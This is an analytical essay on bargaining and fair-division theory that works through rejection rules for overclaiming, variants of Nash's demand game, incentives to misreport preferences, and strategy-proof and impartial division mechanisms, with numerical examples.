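Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $10 and Bob claims $6. Both apply the 10% penalty from Garrabrant's worked example in *Cooperative oracles nonexploited bargaining*. For every dollar that one of them falls short of their own claim, they take another 10 cents off the other's share. Bob keeps the same claim and penalty rate whatever Alice does.

Let c be Alice's claim. If c is more than $4, the two claims exceed the money by c − 4. Alice falls short of her claim by this excess plus a tenth of Bob's shortfall, and Bob falls short of his by the excess plus a tenth of hers. The two shortfalls are therefore equal. Calling each of them s, we have

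s = (c − 4) + 0.1s, so s = (c − 4)/0.9.

Alice gets c − s, which simplifies to (40 − c)/9, and Bob gets 6 − s.

| Alice's claim | Alice gets | Bob gets | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $4.00 | $6.00 | $0.00 |
| $5.00 | $3.89 | $4.89 | $1.22 |
| $6.00 | $3.78 | $3.78 | $2.44 |
| $6.50 | $3.72 | $3.22 | $3.06 |

Each extra dollar that Alice claims increases her shortfall by $1.11, so she ends up 11 cents worse off. With a penalty of k per dollar, she loses k/(1 − k) for each extra dollar she claims. Claiming less than $4 doesn't help her either. If she claims $3, any split that gives her between $3 and $4 is acceptable to both, so she gets $4 at best.

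The result also holds when the penalty isn't a straight line. Bob's rule is in effect a descending list of outcomes that starts with $4 for Alice and $6 for himself. Alice's claim determines only how far down the list they go before they agree, so she does best by claiming $4, which gets her the top outcome. A commenter on *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* described an agent's rule as a function that sets, for each payoff the agent might receive, the most it will let the other side have. The other side can't exploit the rule as long as this limit rises with the agent's own payoff.

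The same holds when Alice makes a single offer and Bob accepts or refuses. If he thinks her fair share is $4 and she tries to keep $5, he accepts slightly less than four times in five. With a margin of two cents per extra dollar, each expects $3.98. Trying to take the extra dollar costs her two cents and him $2.02.

This imbalance is a weakness of gentle penalties. In the table, raising the claim from $6 to $6.50 costs Alice 6 cents and Bob 56 cents. With a 10% penalty the ratio is always one to ten, because Bob loses the excess and Alice loses only the penalty on it. The rule stops Alice from profiting by overclaiming, but it gives Bob little protection if she overclaims for some other reason. She may sincerely believe she deserves $6.50, she may have miscalculated, or she may expect a high claim today to win her an extra dime in next month's negotiations, which would more than make up for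 the 6 cents.

### The best claim and the honest claim

The formula (40 − c)/9 doesn't depend on what Alice thinks is fair. Her best claim is $4 because that is what Bob's claim leaves her. If she thinks $6 is fair for her, claiming $6 costs her 22 cents. If Bob had claimed $4, her best claim would have been $6, even if she thought $5 each was fair.

Yudkowsky's promises therefore cover the difference between what an agent claims and what others think it should get, but not the difference between what it claims and what it believes it should get. Economists call a procedure strategy-proof if an honest report is always best, whatever the others report. The rejection rule isn't strategy-proof. Bob's commitment removes Alice's incentive to claim more than he will grant, but gives her an incentive to tell him that she shares his standard, whether or not she does.

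Agreement saves money, but if Alice and Bob each think $6 is their own fair share and each adapts to the other's view, they will both claim $4 and leave $2 unassigned. To divide the full amount, one of them has to keep their claim fixed while the other adapts, and the one whose claim is fixed gets $6. The proof assumed that Bob's claim was fixed. The case for Alice's honesty depends on that assumption, but the assumption benefits Bob just as much. An agent that can commit to a skewed standard of fairness before the other side chooses can therefore still profit from it.

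### Every shared standard enforces itself

If Bob claims $6, Alice does best by claiming $4, and if she claims $4, he does best by claiming $6. The same is true of $5 and $5, and of $9 and $1. Every pair of claims that adds up to $10 is a Nash equilibrium.

Game theorists know this problem from Nash's demand game, in which two players name their demands at the same time. They get what they asked for if the demands fit within the total, and nothing otherwise. In *Divide-the-Dollar game revisited*, Anbarci (2001) considers it a major setback of the one-dollar version that every division is an equilibrium outcome. The rejection rule greatly reduces the loss from a clash. When the claims exceed $10 by $1, for example, the parties destroy $1.22 instead of everything. But the self-enforcing divisions are the same as in Nash's game.

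The acceptance formula for single offers also works for any share the responder considers fair. Suppose she decides that her fair share of $10 is $8. She can accept any lower offer with a probability slightly below $2 divided by the amount the proposer would keep, so she would accept $5 just under 40% of the time. A proposer who takes her policy as given then does best by offering $8. A commenter on *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum* describes this case, regards the responder's policy as a threat, and thinks the proposer should treat it like any other greedy demand and offer $8 only rarely.

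A responder gains from claiming more than half only if she uses the right formula. A reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why a responder who publishes her policy first should settle for half, and suggested that she accept with a probability equal to the square of the share she is offered. The proposer would then do best by offering two thirds of the money. She would accept that offer only four times in nine, so she would get $2.96 on average, less than she would from an even split. A reply pointed out that she could easily fix this. The formula in the previous paragraph does so, and it would get her $8 from a proposer who has no standard of his own, so the arithmetic alone does not single out $5.

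Economists have found several ways to change the demand game so that only one division survives. Anbarci does it with another penalty for excessive demands. If Alice and Bob each demand $6, her demand leaves him $4, which is two thirds of what he asked for. Anbarci's rule then cuts her own demand to two thirds, which gives her $4. In general, if she demands x and Bob demands y, and the demands don't fit, she gets

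x(10 − x)/y.

If Bob demands $6, she would still get $4 by demanding $4, but she would get $4.17 by demanding $5. Her best reply is therefore $5, whereas under the rejection rule it is $4. The product x(10 − x) is largest at $5 whatever Bob demands, so she has no reason to demand less when he demands more, and both end up demanding half.

Other versions let the players correct incompatible demands in a second stage. Cetemen and Karagözoğlu let the less greedy player propose how to share out the excess, and competition for that role brings both demands down to half. *Implementing egalitarianism in a class of Nash demand games* instead lets the greedier player revise his demand. If he keeps his original demand, nobody gets anything. The probability of a deal rises steadily as he gives up more, and the deal is certain if he accepts the share that his original demand would have left the other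 player. This resembles the rejection rule, since a player who asks for more is less likely to get it, but here an equal split is the expected result. With $10 to divide, there is one other equilibrium, in which both players demand everything, one is chosen at random to revise his demand and lowers it to $5, and the deal goes through half the time, so each player expects only $2.50.

*Punishing greediness in Divide-the-dollar games* (Rachmilevitch, 2016) examines an earlier scheme by Steven Brams and Alan Taylor for punishing greed, which favours the least greedy player. If both players demand nearly the whole dollar, the one who demands slightly less gets nearly all of it, despite being almost as greedy.

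Nash's own remedy was to suppose that demands slightly above the total might still turn out to be compatible, with a probability that falls as the demands rise. As this uncertainty shrinks, the equilibria of the game can converge to his bargaining solution. But *Nash’s demand game and resource-allocation* shows that this result depends on the kind of uncertainty. When the uncertainty is about the resource itself rather than the players' utilities, several economically plausible versions still allow any point on the Pareto frontier as an equilibrium outcome.

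The economist Rasmusen explains why a risk of breakdown can lead to an even split. Whoever has the bigger share loses more if talks fail, so they have less reason to be tough. Suppose being a little tougher would gain either person five cents but raise the chance of a breakdown by one percentage point. That added risk costs someone who expects $6 six cents on average, and someone who expects $4 four cents. Only the person with the smaller share should be tougher, which moves the shares closer together.

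The rejection rule has no such effect because the penalty depends on how far a claim exceeds the other party's standard. If Alice claims a dollar more than Bob would leave her, she loses 11 cents whether he would have left her $2 or $8, so the person with the larger share is under no more pressure than the person with the smaller one.

The economists' penalties, which an agent might therefore want to use instead, decide in advance what is fair. *Implementing egalitarianism in a class of Nash demand games* puts both players' utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 before comparing how greedy they are. Without a common scale, someone who measures in cents looks greedier than someone who measures in dollars. Alice and Bob disagreed about how to divide $100 because they valued money differently. They would also disagree about whether to count in dollars or in utilities, and about which scale to use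 for the utilities.

Yudkowsky expects the parties to converge on what he calls the "Galactic Schelling Point". A Schelling point is an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too. One commenter took this point to be Nash's solution, arguing that it is the only reasonable formula unaffected by rescaling the utilities. But rescaling doesn't affect the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution either. According to *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, there is no strong reason to expect advanced AI systems to bargain in similar enough ways to make compatible demands. The rejection rule can sustain a shared standard, but the parties need some other way to arrive at one.

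### When the opponent adjusts

Even the limited guarantee that Alice can't gain by claiming more than Bob will grant holds only under four conditions. Bob's rule must not depend on her claim, and the penalty must not be zero. Bob must know what a deal and a refusal are each worth to Alice. Alice must know that she is dealing with Bob, or with people who all behave as he does.

Yudkowsky warned against choosing the descending list of outcomes differently for different opponents. Suppose Bob starts from a claim of $6 but gives up half of any excess. If Alice claims $6, he comes down to $5, and they each fall $1.11 short of their claims. Bob gets $3.89, which is 11 cents more than the $3.78 he would have got by holding firm. But Alice gets $4.89, when she would have got $4 by accepting his standard. Anyone who reads his procedure will therefore claim $6 or more, and he will rarely get the $6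 he would have got from someone who claimed $4.

Alice can gain from overclaiming even if he is less generous than this. With a 10% penalty, she gains whenever he concedes more than 10 cents for each dollar of excess. To deter overclaiming, he has to keep the fraction he concedes below the penalty rate. An arbitrator who tosses a coin to decide whose claim to follow encourages overclaiming much more, because each extra dollar claimed brings the claimant 50 cents on average.

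In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader argued that any agent that changes its definition of fairness in response to other agents' is trivially exploitable. Another replied that only some kinds of change have this effect. An agent could ask for more from agents who will grant more and otherwise keep to its usual standard. Nobody can exploit such an agent, but it will exploit anyone who is too generous, as Alice does when she claims $6 from a modest Bob. Bob's concessions are also still dangerous if he makes them slowly, by revising his standard after many failed deals instead of during a single one.

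### When the penalty is zero or misses its target

With no penalty, the rule is Armstrong's, and Alice loses nothing by overclaiming. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post came close to the later acceptance rule but left out the penalty. In the four-round prisoner's dilemma, where Alice thinks (12, 12) is fair and Bob thinks (11, 13) is, the commenter suggested that she accept Bob's proposal 80% of the time and otherwise fall back on (8, 8). Bob then expects

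0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12,

exactly what Alice thinks he should get, and she expects 10.4. An objection was that she does worse than the fair outcome and Bob doesn't. The thread also contains the repair, which is to give Bob slightly less than she considers fair. If she accepts 79% of the time, he expects 11.95 and she expects 10.37. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* treats this small subtraction as the missing piece.

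A penalty that seems large enough to deter unfair offers may not be if the agent is wrong about the other side's payoffs. Suppose the responder in the $10 ultimatum game accepts $4 offers 83% of the time, expecting such an offer to cost the proposer two cents on average compared with an even split. If he has an alternative she doesn't know about, he collects it the 17% of the time she refuses. An alternative worth more than about 12 cents would make $4 his better offer. If she accepted $4 only 75% of the time, his alternative would have to be worth more than $2. A steeper penalty therefore allows for larger errors about his payoffs, but she also loses the $4 more often when someone makes that offer anyway.

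Yudkowsky gives an example in which the rule fails because two sellers apply it separately. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a buyer wants 100 boxes of paperclips, which are worth $3 each to him. A seller thinks $2 a box is fair, which would leave him $100 better off. He insists on $1.50, so she agrees to sell him only 50 boxes at that price. He would gain only $75, so she seems to have penalised him. But the shop next door makes him the same offer, so he buys 50 boxes from each and gains $150. Each seller therefore has to work out the buyer's total gain from all his opportunities, including those that other sellers' penalties create.

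Such errors also give a proposer a reason to hide his alternatives or misstate how much he values a deal. He can lie about his preferences in this way while stating his standard of fairness honestly.

### Lenient responders

Suppose again that a proposer can't tell strict responders, who accept $3 offers 70% of the time, from lenient ones, who accept them 90% of the time. Compared with offering $5, offering $3 loses him 10 cents on average with each strict responder and gains him $1.30 with each lenient one. The gain from one lenient responder therefore offsets the losses from thirteen strict ones, which gives the earlier threshold of one in fourteen.

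The strict responders can respond by accepting $3 less often. If a fraction q of responders is lenient, the average loss that each strict responder imposes on the proposer must exceed

1.30 × q/(1 − q).

The table shows what this requires. The last column divides the loss by two, because a $3 offer is $2 below the fair share.

| Lenient responders | Strict responders must accept $3 less often than | Loss imposed, per dollar below $5 |
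|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14 | 70.0% | 5 cents |
| 1 in 10 | 69.4% | 7 cents |
| 1 in 5 | 66.8% | 16 cents |
| 1 in 2 | 52.9% | 65 cents |

If one in five responders is lenient, the strict ones therefore have to refuse only about three more offers in every hundred. The refusal rate they need rises quickly as the share of lenient responders grows. If more than about 79% are lenient, a proposer does better by offering $3 even if the strict ones never accept it.

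Responders who accept everything do more damage. For each dollar the proposer cuts from his offer, he gains a dollar from every such responder he meets, so the penalty per dollar must exceed the odds of meeting one. The penalty of two cents per dollar used earlier for single offers fails if more than one responder in 51 accepts everything. If one in ten does, the penalty must exceed 11 cents.

Real populations can be much stricter than this. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* reports an ultimatum experiment in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30%. If strict responders accepted $3 only half the time, they could deter offers of $3 until people who accept them 90% of the time slightly outnumbered them. The two groups in the experiment had different attitudes to unfair offers, so an agent entering a new population can't rely on figures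 from another one.

A strict responder alone bears the cost of her strictness. A commenter on *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum* imagines a proposer who plans to offer $2 because most people accept it, but learns that this responder often rejects anything below $5. The commenter leaves open what he should do. If he can adjust his offer to her policy and has no conflicting standard of his own, he should offer her $5. If he has to make everyone the same offer, or doesn't learn of her policy in time, he will offer $2. She would accept about 62% of the time and average $1.24 instead of the $2 she could have taken. Her refusals are too rare to change what he offers, so in that population she would do better to accept.

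### Claims made under uncertainty

Lenient people create the same difficulty when both sides state claims. Suppose each side gets what it claimed if the claims fit within the total, and Alice doesn't know how much Bob will grant her. If his claim leaves room for another dollar, she gains a dollar by asking for it. If it doesn't, asking costs her k/(1 − k) dollars, or 11 cents with a 10% penalty. She should therefore keep raising her claim until the chance that Bob will grant it has fallen to k. With a 10% penalty, she does best by claiming an amount that Bob has only a 10% chance of considering fair.

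Suppose she thinks the amount he will grant is equally likely to be anywhere from $3 to $7. Her best claim is then $6.60. If Bob is equally unsure about her, he also claims $6.60, each gets $3.04, and they destroy $3.91 of the $10. With a 50% penalty, as in Yudkowsky's illustrative list, each would claim $5, the middle of the range, and they would destroy nothing.

So a gentle penalty destroys less value than a harsher one when Alice and Bob sincerely disagree about what is fair, but it can destroy more when they are guessing how much they can get away with claiming.

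Most of this uncertainty is about what the other side will accept, so being able to read its decision procedure helps. If Alice can read that Bob will grant her $4 and no more, any penalty above zero makes $4 her best claim, so Bob can keep the penalty very small. For this reason, one commenter on Yudkowsky's post called punishing unfairness the "training wheels" of cooperation between agents who disagree about what is fair.

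## Lying about preferences rather than fairness

Suppose the car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the buyer, and they agree to split the surplus equally, at a price of $6,500. The buyer then says that the car is worth only $6,000 to him. That would make the surplus $1,000, so he offers $5,500. The seller accepts under her rejection rule because the offer looks exactly fair. He gains $2,500 and she gains $500.

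The buyer lied about how much he wants the car. His claim isn't skewed, because he stated his real standard of fairness and applied it correctly. Daniel Kokotajlo raised this problem in the comments on Udell's *Abadarian Trades* (2022), a post that recommends the rejection rule. He asked whether a partner could exploit a responder who believes whatever the partner tells her about his utilities. Tom Shlomi replied that the responder does need some idea of the partner's real utilities. He thought that most of what remains unsolved in bargaining theory is how to make honesty advantageous.

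Agreeing on a standard of fairness doesn't prevent lying about preferences, because most standards take utilities as input. In the $100 example, Alice's utility is the number of dollars she gets and Bob's is the square root of his. Nash's solution, which maximises the product of their gains, gives Bob $33.33. If he says that his utility also rises in proportion to his dollars, the problem looks symmetric and he gets $50. The same lie raises his share from $38.20 to $50 under Kalai–Smorodinsky, which gives each party the same fraction of their best possible gain. The lie gains him nothing if they have agreed to divide the money equally.

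### Every efficient rule rewards some lie

Stuart Armstrong, who proposed giving each party what the other considers fair, shows in *In the Pareto world liars prosper* that these formulas are not unusually vulnerable to lying. Suppose a rule turns two parties' reported utilities into an outcome that is always Pareto-efficient according to the reports, and treats the parties alike when their reports are symmetric. Then one of them can gain by lying in at least one situation.

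The proof uses two situations with five options each. The rule may choose one option or a lottery between options. In the pairs below, Alice's utility comes first.

| Option | True utilities, situation 1 | True utilities, situation 2 | Reported utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| B | (0.95, 0.95) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.95, 0.4) |
| C | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| D | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) |
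| E | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) |

If both are honest in situation 1, the rule must pick B, which gives each of them 0.95. Suppose Bob instead claims that B is worth only 0.4 to him, which produces the reports in the last column. According to these reports, the efficient outcomes are the lotteries between A and B and the lotteries between B and C. Any of these lotteries that gives A some chance rewards Bob's lie, because he really gets 1 from A and 0.95 from B. To avoid rewarding him, the rule must pick B or a lottery between B and C.

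If both are honest in situation 2, the rule must pick E, which gives each of them 0.55. Suppose Alice claims that B is worth 0.95 to her instead of 0.6, and D 0.6 instead of 0.4. Her lie produces the same reports as Bob's did, so the rule must give the same answer. If that answer is B or a lottery between B and C, Alice really gets at least 0.6, which is more than 0.55. So whatever the rule does with these reports, either Alice or Bob gains by lying.

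The liar may gain little. If the rule equalises the reported utilities, Bob's lie gives A probability 11/31 and B probability 20/31, and his true utility is about 0.97 instead of 0.95. The proof applies only to rules that can handle situations like these. Halving a sum of money is efficient and symmetric, and lying can't affect it, but five options like those in the table can't be halved. The liar also has to know the options and the other party's utilities, as Armstrong confirmed in the comments, and make the lie believable.

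Armstrong (2013) notes in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* that agents can still gain by lying when the disagreement point is fixed from outside, because the proof does not depend on that point. Giving up efficiency can remove the incentive to lie. If Alice and Bob toss a coin and the winner chooses the outcome, neither has a reason to lie, but in situation 1 each would get 0.5 on average instead of 0.95.

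### How much a liar can take

A liar who knows an honest partner's utilities can often gain much more than the increase from 0.95 to 0.97. In *Lying in negotiations*, Armstrong calls an outcome admissible if the agreed bargaining solution would pick it for some utility function the liar could report. The liar can get his favourite admissible outcome by reporting the function that produces it. This argument assumes that the solution depends only on the disagreement point and the two utility functions, that the liar knows his partner's function, and that his partner reports hers honestly. The solution doesn't have to be efficient or symmetric. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, every outcome better than disagreement for both parties is admissible.

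In the earlier example of two people choosing a time to meet, the payoffs to the first and second person are 3 and 1 for slot 1, 1 and 3 for slot 2, 1 each for slot 3, and 0 each for no meeting. If both report their payoffs honestly, Nash's solution is a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, which gives each of them 2 on average. If the second person instead claims that slot 1 is worth −1 to him, which is worse than no meeting, the probability of slot 1 falls to 1/8. If he claims it is worth −3 or less, Nash's solution is slot 2 for certain, so he gets 3 and the first person gets 1.

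The car buyer can be even greedier if he knows that the seller would take anything over $5,000. He can say the car is worth $5,002 to him and pay $5,001. Armstrong concludes that insisting on a fair share of the gains does not protect against such a liar, since the victim may get barely more than the disagreement payoff and still think she made a good deal.

If both parties lie like this, they usually get nothing. A seller who says the car is worth $7,998 to her and a buyer who says it is worth $5,002 to him will see no surplus and lose the $3,000 they could have shared by trading. A commenter on *In the Pareto world liars prosper* relates Armstrong's proof to the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that if only the buyer knows what the car is worth to him and only the seller knows what it is worth to her, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without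 outside money.

An agent who lies about his preferences can choose among the admissible outcomes, which is harmless if they are all acceptable. When money is divided equally, there is only one admissible outcome. When a coin toss decides who chooses, a liar can influence only what happens if he wins, and in that case he would get his favourite outcome by being honest. But a solution that achieves more gains from trade has to depend more on the parties' stated preferences, which gives a liar more outcomes to choose from.

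### When both parties distort their utilities

Armstrong left open whether repeated lying and counter-lying would stabilize. Economists had already studied this question as a "distortion game", in which each party chooses a utility function to report, an agreed bargaining solution determines the outcome from those reports, and each party values that outcome by its true utilities.

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, analysed the division of a single good under Nash's solution. In the $100 example, let x be Alice's dollars, and suppose she reports a utility of xᵃ and Bob reports (100 − x)ᵇ. The exponents can be any positive numbers up to 1. With an exponent of 1, utility rises in proportion to money. A lower exponent means that the person is risk-averse, preferring a sure sum to a gamble with the same average. Nash's solution maximises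 xᵃ(100 − x)ᵇ, which gives Alice

x = 100a/(a + b).

If both report their true exponents, 1 for Alice and ½ for Bob, Alice gets $66.67. But each party's share rises with the exponent they report, whatever the other reports. Bob therefore reports 1, Alice can do no better than report truthfully, and each gets $50, an equal split they could have made without any reports. Crawford and Varian's general result is that both parties do best to report the least risk-averse utilities allowed, which leads to an equal division. Unlike Armstrong's liar, Bob doesn't need to know anything about Alice's utilities.

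This result depends on a ban on reports that show a taste for risk. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, sees no reason why someone willing to lie would obey the ban. In his version of the game, if the two reports don't produce the kind of frontier Nash's solution needs, a coin toss decides who gets everything.

Suppose Alice claims that $70 is worth only half as much to her as $100. Nash's solution never gives a party less than half of the highest utility they have reported, so Bob must let her have at least $70 or face the coin toss. To him, $30 is really worth √30, or about 5.5, and an even chance of $100 is worth 5. He therefore does best to match her claim by reporting that $30 is worth half as much to him as $100, and they settle at $70 for Alice and $30 for Bob.

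Alice could push her share up to $75, where Bob would be just as happy with the coin toss. If Bob commits to his report first, he can hold her to $50. Every division in between is an equilibrium, including the honest one. Gómez's own example has two goods but the same utilities, and gives the same range. Lying about a utility function therefore works much like making a skewed claim about fairness, and in both cases whoever commits first has an advantage.

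When there are several goods, the parties can also lie about which they prefer. Suppose Alice and Bob inherit a cabin and a boat and can share the use of each in any proportion. Out of 100 points, Alice gives the cabin 60 and the boat 40, and Bob gives them 80 and 20. With honest reports, Nash's solution gives Alice the boat and a sixth of the cabin, worth 50 points to her. Bob gets the rest of the cabin, worth 67 to him. If Alice instead claims that the cabin is worth 70 to her and the boat 30, she gets the boat and two sevenths of the cabin, which are really worth 57 to her. She gains by understating the value of the boat, which she gets, and overstating the value of the cabin, most of which goes to Bob. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) finds that the same tactic works under the egalitarian rule.

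Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, showed that when both parties distort their preferences, they can end up with the division a market would have produced. If Alice and Bob each get 50 tokens, and the cabin costs 70 and the boat 30, Alice buys the boat and spends her other 20 tokens on two sevenths of the cabin. Bob spends his 50 on the remaining five sevenths. If both report 70 and 30 as their own values in the distortion game, many divisions are equally good by those reports, and the game lets them break the tie by choosing the market's division. Neither can then gain by changing their report.

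Sobel's result holds for both Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extends it to any number of people who bring goods of their own, and to every bargaining rule that is efficient and leaves nobody worse off than they would be without a deal. If everyone lies in this way, it may not matter which of these rules they agreed to use. But several divisions are still possible. Prices of 60 and 40 would also sell everything, leaving Alice with 50 points and Bob with 67, while prices of 80 and 20 would leave Alice with 62.5 and Bob with 50. The game can also have equilibria with more complicated reports, and some of these equilibria are inefficient.

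Simpler reports don't remove the incentive to lie. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) describes a case in which people report only whether each item is worth 1 or 0 to them. One of them can still raise their expected utility under Nash's solution from 1/2 to 11/20 by lying. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) proposes a solution for which a mediator asks each party only which direction they would like to move from a given proposal. Bob then gains nothing by reporting a straighter utility curve, but he can still lie about the direction.

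### Which rules are safe from lies

Very few rules are strategy-proof, meaning that no one can gain by lying about their preferences. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, considers rules under which people rank a finite list of options, without ties, and the rankings determine each option's chance of being chosen. He proves that such a rule can be strategy-proof only if it is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one person's ranking or can choose only between two options fixed in advance. For instance, a group could draw one ballot at random and adopt its first choice, or draw two options at random and take a majority vote between them.

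If there are at least three options, and the rule never picks one that everybody ranks below some other option, it must be a random dictatorship, meaning that a lottery picks the person whose favourite wins, with odds that don't depend on anyone's ballot. If the rule must also never use a lottery when another would be better for everyone, the same person must always decide.

Bargaining solutions use utilities, which contain more information than rankings, but with three or more options, the only strategy-proof rules that always adopt a unanimous favourite are still random dictatorships. Aanund Hylland proved this in an unpublished paper, and Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005) give a simpler proof in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*. They illustrate how bad these rules can be with a thousand people who each have a different favourite but all agree on the second-best option. A random dictatorship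 never chooses this obvious compromise. Other strategy-proof rules exist if utilities can't differ by less than some minimum amount, but as that minimum shrinks, these rules approach random dictatorship.

The theorems assume that people could have any preferences. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob are setting a thermostat, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from their ideal. If they average their reports, Alice, who wants 20 degrees and expects Bob to say 24, will say 16. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, prove that under averaging, all but at most one participant exaggerate as much as they can in equilibrium. If Alice and Bob instead use the middle value of her report, his report and a fixed default of 21, neither can gain by lying. This rule doesn't help them divide $100. Alice's ideal is to get all of it and Bob's is for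 her to get none, so the middle value is always the default.

When people divide several goods and care only about their own share, a designer can remove the incentive to lie by discarding some of the goods. *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012) starts from Nash's solution and lets each person keep only part of their bundle. With two people, Alice keeps a fraction equal to Bob's reported utility from his bundle divided by his reported utility from all the goods. Her final utility is therefore proportional to the product of her utility from her bundle and Bob's reported utility from his. Nash's solution maximises this product if she reports honestly, so she can't gain by lying.

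With the cabin and the boat, Alice keeps two thirds of her bundle and Bob keeps half of his, which leaves each with about 33 points. This is worse than sharing both goods equally, which would have given each of them 50. The method works better when tastes differ more. If Alice valued the boat at 90 and the cabin at 10, and Bob the reverse, each would keep 81 points. With any number of people, the method gives everyone at least 37% of the value they would get under Nash's solution, and no truthful method can guarantee everyone more than half of that value.

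Truthful rules for two people come closer to the ideal when the aim is a high total utility. Cheung (2016), in *Better Strategyproof Mechanisms without Payments or Prior*, scales each person's utilities so that all the goods together are worth 1 to that person, and gives a rule for two goods that always achieves at least 5/6 of the highest possible total. Cheung's calculations show that no truthful rule that hands out everything can improve on this guarantee by more than a billionth. For any number of goods, another of Cheung's rules guarantees about 68% of the highest possible total.

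More simply, the car's owner can name a price without asking what the car is worth to the buyer, and a commenter on *Lying in negotiations* says this is common in practice. If she asks $6,500, a buyer who values the car at $8,000 can't lower the price by saying he values it less. But a buyer who really values it at $6,000 walks away, and the two of them lose a surplus of $1,000.

### Judging only the others

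Groups of three or more can avoid relying on what people say about themselves. *Impartial division of a dollar* (De Clippel, Moulin and Tideman, 2008) considers partners who have to share a profit and disagree about who deserves what. Each partner reports only how much the others deserve relative to one another, and this report doesn't affect that partner's own share. If some division agrees with all the reports, the profit must be divided that way.

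With three partners, only one rule meets these conditions. Under this rule, the fraction of the money that Alice gets is

1/(1 + b + c),

where b is how many times as much Carol deserves as Alice, according to Bob, and c is how many times as much Bob deserves as Alice, according to Carol. The formulas for Bob and Carol are analogous.

Suppose they have $12 and their opinions all fit a division of $6 for Alice, $4 for Bob and $2 for Carol. Bob therefore says that Carol deserves a third as much as Alice, and Carol says that Bob deserves two thirds as much as Alice. Alice gets 1/(1 + 1/3 + 2/3), or half of the money. Now suppose Alice decides that Bob and Carol deserve the same amount. She still gets $6, but Bob's share falls to $3.43 and Carol's rises to $2.40. The shares now add up to $11.83, so the partners have to throw away the other 17 cents.

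Bob's and Carol's reports determine Alice's share. For any reports they make, exactly one report by Alice would fit with theirs, and if she made it, the partners would have to get the division they all agreed on. Since her own report can't affect her share, she must get the same share as in that division, whatever she reports.

With three partners, some money is lost whenever the reports are inconsistent. Almost all the money is lost if Alice thinks Bob deserves far more than Carol, Bob thinks Carol deserves far more than Alice, and Carol thinks Alice deserves far more than Bob. The waste at least gives all three a reason to talk until they agree.

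Four or more partners can always divide the full amount. Any pair of partners can now be judged by at least two others, so the rule combines those opinions, for example by taking their geometric mean. It splits the money into one equal part per partner and assigns each part to a different partner. That partner's opinions don't count for that part, and they receive whatever is left of it after the others take their shares. Partners therefore can't increase their own leftovers by misreporting.

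Two people can't use the method, because each has only one other person to judge and so has no relative shares to report. If each instead reported how much of the total the other deserves, and the shares had to add up to the total, any report by Bob that raised Alice's share would lower his own, which the method forbids. Two people must therefore either ignore the reports or sometimes waste money, as they do under Armstrong's rule.

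If there are three or more children in the jellychip puzzle, having each child judge only the others would stop them from exaggerating their own efforts, but it wouldn't prevent collusion. Suppose Alice says that Carol deserves almost nothing compared with Bob, Bob says that Carol deserves almost nothing compared with Alice, and Carol reports honestly. Alice's share of the $12 then rises to about $7.20 and Bob's to about $4.80, while Carol gets almost nothing.

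### Reading preferences instead of asking for them

If Alice can read Bob's decision procedure, she doesn't have to take his word for what he wants. Armstrong suggests inspecting an opponent's code or history, and perhaps refusing to trade with anyone whose preferences are hard to discover. He also suggests hiding one's own utilities and bargaining with many people at once, so that nobody can tailor a lie to one known victim. Reading helps less if only one side can do it. If Bob can read Alice but she can't read him, he has all the knowledge Armstrong's stronger result requires.

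Even when Alice and Bob can read each other's code, Bob can gain by sending an agent with preferences that favor him in the bargaining. For example, he could send one whose utility really does rise in proportion to its dollars. Alice would read its code correctly and it would tell her no lies, but under Nash's solution it would get Bob $50 instead of $33.33. Similarly, one of the people arranging a meeting could build an assistant that really would rather have no meeting than meet in slot 1.

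An agent that really has preferences its owner doesn't share can harm the owner more than one that only pretends to have them, because it acts on them. If slot 1 turns out to be the only time available, the assistant will turn it down and its owner will lose the meeting. Bob's agent might stake his $50 on a coin toss that pays $101, a gamble he would hate. But he can avoid most of this risk by using the agent for one deal and then taking the money.

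Shlomi's answer, in the comments on *Abadarian Trades*, is to bargain with a newly built agent as though it had its creator's utilities, and with a self-modified agent as though it still had its original ones. Kokotajlo was less worried about dishonesty because he was imagining agents that can read each other's entire histories, including those of the agents that built them. Shlomi expected bargaining to go well in that case if the agents try to bargain well. But reading an agent's history is much harder than reading its current code. The code may show that the agent is indifferent to risk without showing who made it that way, or why.

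Even with a full history, Alice has to judge which preferences to accept. A company that makes thousands of small deals has a good reason to use an agent that is indifferent to risk, because its gains and losses will average out whether or not anyone reads the code. If she treats that agent as a trick, the company gets less than it should under their shared standard, but accepting Bob's agent at face value gives people a reason to build more like it. She could ask whether the creator would have chosen the same preferences if the other side couldn't see them. However, Bob might build his agent before she has settled on a policy towards such agents, and if it can't be changed, she may have to choose between accepting its preferences and losing the deal.

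## Making the commitment hold against rival commitments

Suppose a proposer binds himself to offer $1 of $10 before he has read the responder's policy. With the two-cent penalty used earlier, he would have done slightly better on average by offering $5, but he can no longer change his offer. The responder's rejection rule deters only proposers who see it before they choose and then respond to it. A proposer may deliberately avoid seeing it, for much the same reason that the responder settled her policy before seeing his offer.

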